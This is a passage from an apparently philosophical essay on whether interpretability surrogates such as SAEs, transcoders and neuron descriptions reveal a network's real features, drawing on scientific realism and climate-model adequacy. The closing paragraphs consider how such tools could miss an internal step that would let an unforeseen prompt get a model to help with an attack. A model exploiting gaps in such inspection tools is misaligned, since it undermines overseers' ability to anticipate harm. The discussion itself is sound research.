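But a part can be essential to a surrogate without being in the network. The tidy shortcut for the toy network has four features that together produce $i$. Deleting any one of them makes the surrogate get $i$ wrong on one of the 16 inputs. All four are working parts, yet the network contains none of them. Selective realists would normally infer that a working part is at least approximately true, because success would otherwise be a miracle. That inference is weak here because training explains the success.

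The more important advantage is that researchers can compare the surrogate with the network it is supposed to describe. Psillos has to compare old theories with their successors, which may also be false. The hindsight objection therefore doesn't apply to anything we can measure now in both the surrogate and the network, such as an MLP's output or the effect of an ablation.

The problem partly returns for features, because we can't read the network's features directly and compare them with the surrogate's. We can subtract a feature's direction from an activation and observe the effect, but we can do that with any direction, including one that nobody would call part of the network. For example, Makelov and colleagues patched a direction in GPT-2's layer 8 MLP and found a real effect, even though the model didn't normally send the information through that layer.

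Philosophers have had a similar dispute about brains. Some argue that we have a reason to believe in neural representations that doesn't depend on any theory, because neuroscientists manipulate them in experiments. Drayson (2025), in *Representations are (still) theoretical posits*, replies that these experiments are evidence for representations only because they are evidence for theories that posit them. Recording a neuron's activity isn't enough to show that the activity represents something.

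The same is true of steering a language model. If strengthening a direction makes the model write more about bridges, the direction affects what the model writes. Saying that it represents bridges is a further claim. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers use "feature" for both the internal state and what that state represents, which makes it easy to confuse evidence about one with evidence about the other.

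### Do the same features come back?

Psillos's third condition is about whether anything else could replace a feature, and often something can. Leask and colleagues (2025), among others, concluded that SAE features are not a unique decomposition of a network's activity, and Hu and colleagues repeat this conclusion. In Leask and colleagues' best-known example, a second SAE trained on the first one's feature directions split a feature for Einstein into features for scientists, Germany and famous people. Either description could give almost the same reconstruction.

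Retraining with a different random seed can also change the features. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, cite work in which two runs of a standard SAE had as little as 30% of their features in common. (Braun and colleagues had found standard SAEs fairly repeatable on GPT-2 small, so this clearly varies.) But Song and colleagues think that the instability is mostly fixable. To measure it, they match the features of two dictionaries one to one and average the cosine similarities of the matched pairs, ignoring signs. If $a_i$ is a feature direction in the first dictionary and $a'_{\sigma(i)}$ is its partner in the second, the score is

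$$\max_{\sigma}\ \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac{|a_i\cdot a'_{\sigma(i)}|}{\lVert a_i\rVert\,\lVert a'_{\sigma(i)}\rVert},$$

where $d$ is the number of features and the maximum is over all ways of pairing them. TopK SAEs, which keep exactly $k$ features active on each input, scored about 0.80 on activations from a language model.

Song and colleagues support this with a theorem from sparse coding. Suppose that every activation is a sum of at most $k$ directions from some dictionary, and that no two different sums give the same activation. Then, given enough suitable examples, any dictionary that perfectly reconstructs their activations with $k$ features at a time must match the original except in the order and scale of its features. In a synthetic test with 16 true features, three active at a time, TopK SAEs scored 0.97 against the true dictionary, while standard SAEs scored 0.63.

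This is encouraging, but the theorem assumes much of what we want to find out. It starts from activations that really are sparse sums, while researchers use SAEs partly to learn whether they are. The guarantee also requires $k\binom{d}{k}^2$ examples, which is 940,800 for the synthetic test. Song and colleagues used only 50,000, so consistency is evidently possible with fewer examples than the guarantee requires. For a dictionary with tens of thousands of features, no dataset could be large enough. If the match isn't exact, we don't know how far the conclusion still holds.

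Hu and colleagues cite Gerasimov and colleagues (2026), who found that individual features can differ between SAE runs while the subspaces they occupy recur. For example, one run might find the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another might find those directions rotated by 45 degrees. No feature in one run has a cosine similarity above 0.71 to any feature in the other, but both pairs span the same plane.

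A structural realist would believe in the plane and remain undecided about the axes. This seems right but incomplete. All the SAEs reconstruct the same activations, so they have to cover the directions in which those activations vary most. Some of their agreement about subspaces may therefore come from the activations, and a method that doesn't look for features could have found the same subspaces. We would still need interventions to learn whether and how later layers use the plane.

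### Two networks that agree after a rotation

We can also compare features across separately trained networks. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) did this with nine versions of Pythia-70m, a small language model, each trained from a different random seed, and with a much smaller network that checks brackets. An SAE trained on one version reconstructed another version's activations less accurately than always guessing the average activation would.

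McCann then recorded both networks' activations on the same batch of text and calculated the single rotation that best aligned them. After this rotation, the first network's SAE reconstructed the second network's activations almost as well as an SAE trained on the second network, losing at most 0.025 in explained variance.

We have good reason to expect something like this. Apart from some details of normalisation, we can rotate a transformer's whole residual stream, and rotate all the weights that read from it or write to it to match, without changing any output. The direction (1, 0) therefore has no meaning by itself. Two networks can differ by such a rotation and still have the same relations among their activations, which makes them a good example for structural realists.

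McCann's result supports the claim that the two networks arrange their inputs in nearly the same way, but we can't use it to decide how to divide that arrangement into features. If two sets of activations are the same up to a rotation, any dictionary that reconstructs one will also reconstruct the other once we rotate the dictionary, even if its features are wrong. The Einstein feature and its three replacements would transfer equally well.

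McCann also found that, before the rotation, 98% of the feature directions in one SAE had a similarity above 0.5 to a direction in the other, even though the first SAE didn't work on the other network. This is puzzling because a random rotation should have left the two networks' features pointing in unrelated directions. Perhaps something in how the SAEs were set up, such as a shared starting point, kept their directions close. Whatever the cause, a high similarity between two SAEs doesn't show that they describe both networks correctly.

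### When agreement is evidence

Physicists came to believe in atoms largely because different methods of counting molecules gave similar numbers. Around the time that Smith was calling atoms a form of speech, Jean Perrin was collecting ways to calculate the number of molecules in a standard amount of a substance. These methods relied on phenomena as different as the jiggling of particles in water and radioactive decay. If there were no molecules, it would be very strange for errors in such different experiments to produce similar numbers.

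The philosopher William Wimsatt (1981) generalises this idea in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*. Something is robust if we can detect or derive it in several independent ways, and robustness is a good reason to think that it is real. Wimsatt warns that methods can seem independent when they are not. He discusses a set of mathematical models of group selection, the idea that evolution can favour traits because they benefit a group. The models all implied that group selection was weak, but the biologist Michael Wade then found that they shared simplifying assumptions that biased them towards this result.

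Agreement between methods is weaker evidence when they share a source of error. Suppose each of three methods has a 20% chance of reporting a feature that doesn't exist. If their errors are independent, all three will report it with probability $0.2^3$, or 0.8%. Now suppose that half of each method's errors come from a bias that all three share, so that 10% of the time the bias makes them all report the feature. The chance that they are all wrong is then at least 10%, no matter how many more methods with the same bias we add.

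Two SAEs trained from different seeds differ only in their random starts, so their agreement helps rule out an accident of one run, but not a bias in the objective they share. For example, suppose a network has separate, perpendicular directions for red and for circles, and most of the red things in its training data are circles. When a red circle activates both directions at a strength of 1, two separate features incur a sparsity penalty of 2, while a single "red circle" feature incurs a penalty of only $\sqrt{2}$. If red circles are common enough, every run might learn the merged feature, even though the network represents red and circles separately.

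Comparing SAEs with transcoders or CLTs gives a somewhat more independent check, because a transcoder also has to predict an MLP's output. But all these methods reward sparsity, which encourages merging red and circle into one feature. This is true even of TopK SAEs, which don't penalize the size of their coefficients, because merging two features frees one of the k active slots for another. Better evidence would come from a method that doesn't reward sparsity, or from an intervention that changes red without changing circle. The most convincing evidence would be agreement with a unit found without training a surrogate.

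### Neurons instead of learned features

An MLP neuron is certainly part of the network. It is also less arbitrary than a direction in the residual stream, because the MLP applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately. If two neurons receive 1 and −1, ReLU gives (1, 0). If we first rotate the pair counterclockwise by 45 degrees, apply ReLU and rotate back, we get (1, −1). So we can't freely rotate the neurons as we can the residual stream.

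Cammarata argues that researchers misread the evidence when they turned away from neurons because many seemed to have several unrelated meanings. In an older image model, almost none of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret. Cammarata found that later improvements in architecture, with the same model size and training data, made 99% to 100% of them easy to interpret. Many neurons that seem to mix unrelated concepts started with one concept and extended to related ones. One first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". In the preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B behind the 90% figure, about another 7% of neuron poles had two related functions, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained.

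Cammarata notes that those percentages depend on how one counts a neuron's meanings, and calls the essay a working hypothesis. A neuron has more meanings if we include weak activations, and people can disagree about whether two related meanings are one.

Shone and Dunlap measured what a neuron adds to the output rather than what makes it active. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active on text about a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and on text about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it promotes the word "John", though the inputs look unrelated. Shone and Dunlap also switched neurons off and moved their outputs to other layers, and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning in most layers. They usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, but most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact.

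In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested whether short descriptions can predict what neurons do in a mixture-of-experts model, where a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs. AI agents wrote the descriptions, and another model used them to distinguish passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens. A wrong description would be unlikely to pass this second test, because it had to work on new text written after the description.

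Some of this clarity may come from the router. inneratom-ai found that expert neurons in two other mixture-of-experts models look selective largely because the router sends them similar tokens, but hasn't yet tested this on the model Tigges and colleagues used.

These findings remove the need for a learned dictionary when the question is about an MLP's units, and with it the risk that the units are artifacts of the dictionary. If a question can be answered using either a transcoder or the neurons, it makes sense to start with the neurons.

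But other simplifications are still necessary. Tigges and colleagues ablated the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations, which raised the loss by 2.9%. The pruned model is a surrogate for the full one, so the small rise in loss has the same weaknesses as evidence as any other output match. The weak activations could include large contributions that cancel out, or ones that matter on rare inputs. A neuron's description is also a surrogate, though a very small one. When Tigges and colleagues replaced a neuron's strong activations with values predicted from its description, they reversed 73% of the recoverable damage from ablating the neuron.

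Neurons also don't cover the whole network, since attention has no neurons of this kind and the residual stream has no preferred axes. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects the residual stream, but not the MLPs, to have compression similar to superposition. If that is right, a learned dictionary may still be useful for the information that passes between layers.

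Real units don't guarantee a correct explanation either. The two separate circuits in the four-neuron XOR network consisted entirely of real neurons, but neither was the whole mechanism. Arora and colleagues can trace sparse circuits through neurons without a dictionary, but they still have to choose which neurons to include, and other choices might work just as well.

### A false model that is good enough

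Williams and colleagues reject the assumption that a network has one true decomposition. If they are right, we may be asking too much of surrogates when we expect them to reveal it. Biologists study cells, organs and whole animals without asking which is the real level. Interpretability researchers could likewise judge a decomposition by how well it helps them understand causes, predict behaviour and intervene. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also calls its statistical approach pragmatic.

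The philosopher Wendy Parker has worked out this view in detail for climate models. In *Confirmation and Adequacy-for-Purpose in Climate Modelling* (2009), she argues that scientists can test whether a climate model is adequate for a purpose, such as predicting the global average temperature to within half a degree. She sees little sense in testing whether the model is true, because everyone knows that it isn't. It divides the atmosphere into boxes and replaces clouds with rough formulas.

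A claim of adequacy has to state the purpose, the conditions and the acceptable error, which makes it more precise than most claims that a feature is "real". Judging models by their adequacy also explains why a truer model may be a worse choice. Both hybrids of Drude's and Sommerfeld's theories contained more truth than Drude's theory, but they would have been a poor choice for calculating the Lorenz number.

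In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap found that selected neurons steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods do, but usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Someone who only wants to filter harmful text should probably use the classifier. Its internal workings needn't resemble anything in the language model, as long as it works on the text it will actually receive.

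Climate modellers tune uncertain parameters, such as those for clouds, to get a realistic climate. A tuned model can match past observations because its errors cancel, so Parker warns against assuming that a model that fits the past is adequate for predicting the future.

The climate scientist Jeffrey Kiehl found an example in 2007. Many models reproduced the warming of the twentieth century, although they differed in how sensitive their climate was. They could do this because the models with a more sensitive climate generally had a weaker total forcing, which is how strongly human activity had disturbed the planet's energy balance. Total forcing differed by a factor of about two across the models, and much of that difference came from aerosols, small particles that mostly cool the planet by reflecting sunlight.

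A simple calculation shows why this matters for the future. If we ignore the delay caused by the oceans, we can treat warming as forcing multiplied by sensitivity.

| | Sensitivity (°C per unit of forcing) | Past forcing | Past warming | Future forcing | Future warming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 °C | 4 | 3.2 °C |
| Model B | 0.4 | 2 | 0.8 °C | 4 | 1.6 °C |

The two models give the same past temperatures. If greenhouse gases increase and the air gets cleaner, the uncertain effect of aerosols matters less and both models have about the same forcing. Their forcings no longer offset the difference in sensitivity, so one model predicts twice as much warming as the other. At most one of them is adequate for predicting future warming, which is the purpose people care about most, and we can't tell which from the record of past temperatures.

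Drude's errors, by contrast, kept cancelling in new metals because they had a common cause. Errors in sensitivity and aerosols have no common cause, so they cancel only as long as the two quantities keep their past proportions. To judge whether a false model will be adequate in new conditions, we therefore have to know something about why it has been adequate so far, which requires true beliefs about at least some of the mechanism.

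Networks are easier to test than the climate, as a pragmatist could point out, because anyone with the weights can run a network on a new input and compare its output with the surrogate's prediction. But anyone who can do that doesn't need the surrogate to predict the output. We need a surrogate's predictions most when we can't produce the conditions or haven't thought of them. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, recalls that one of the original reasons for reverse-engineering transformers was to anticipate harmful behaviour in unexpected situations, including in models that don't exist yet.

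For that purpose, adequacy and truth are hard to separate. Suppose someone wants to know whether a model will ever help with a certain kind of attack, and uses a CLT to look for an internal step that recognises such requests. If the CLT skips that step, as it skipped intermediate steps in the toy network, it might match the model on every prompt tested and still not reveal that a new prompt could trigger the step in a different way. The CLT could make harmless errors, such as merging red and circle, and still be adequate here, but it would have to be right about that step and what the step depends on.
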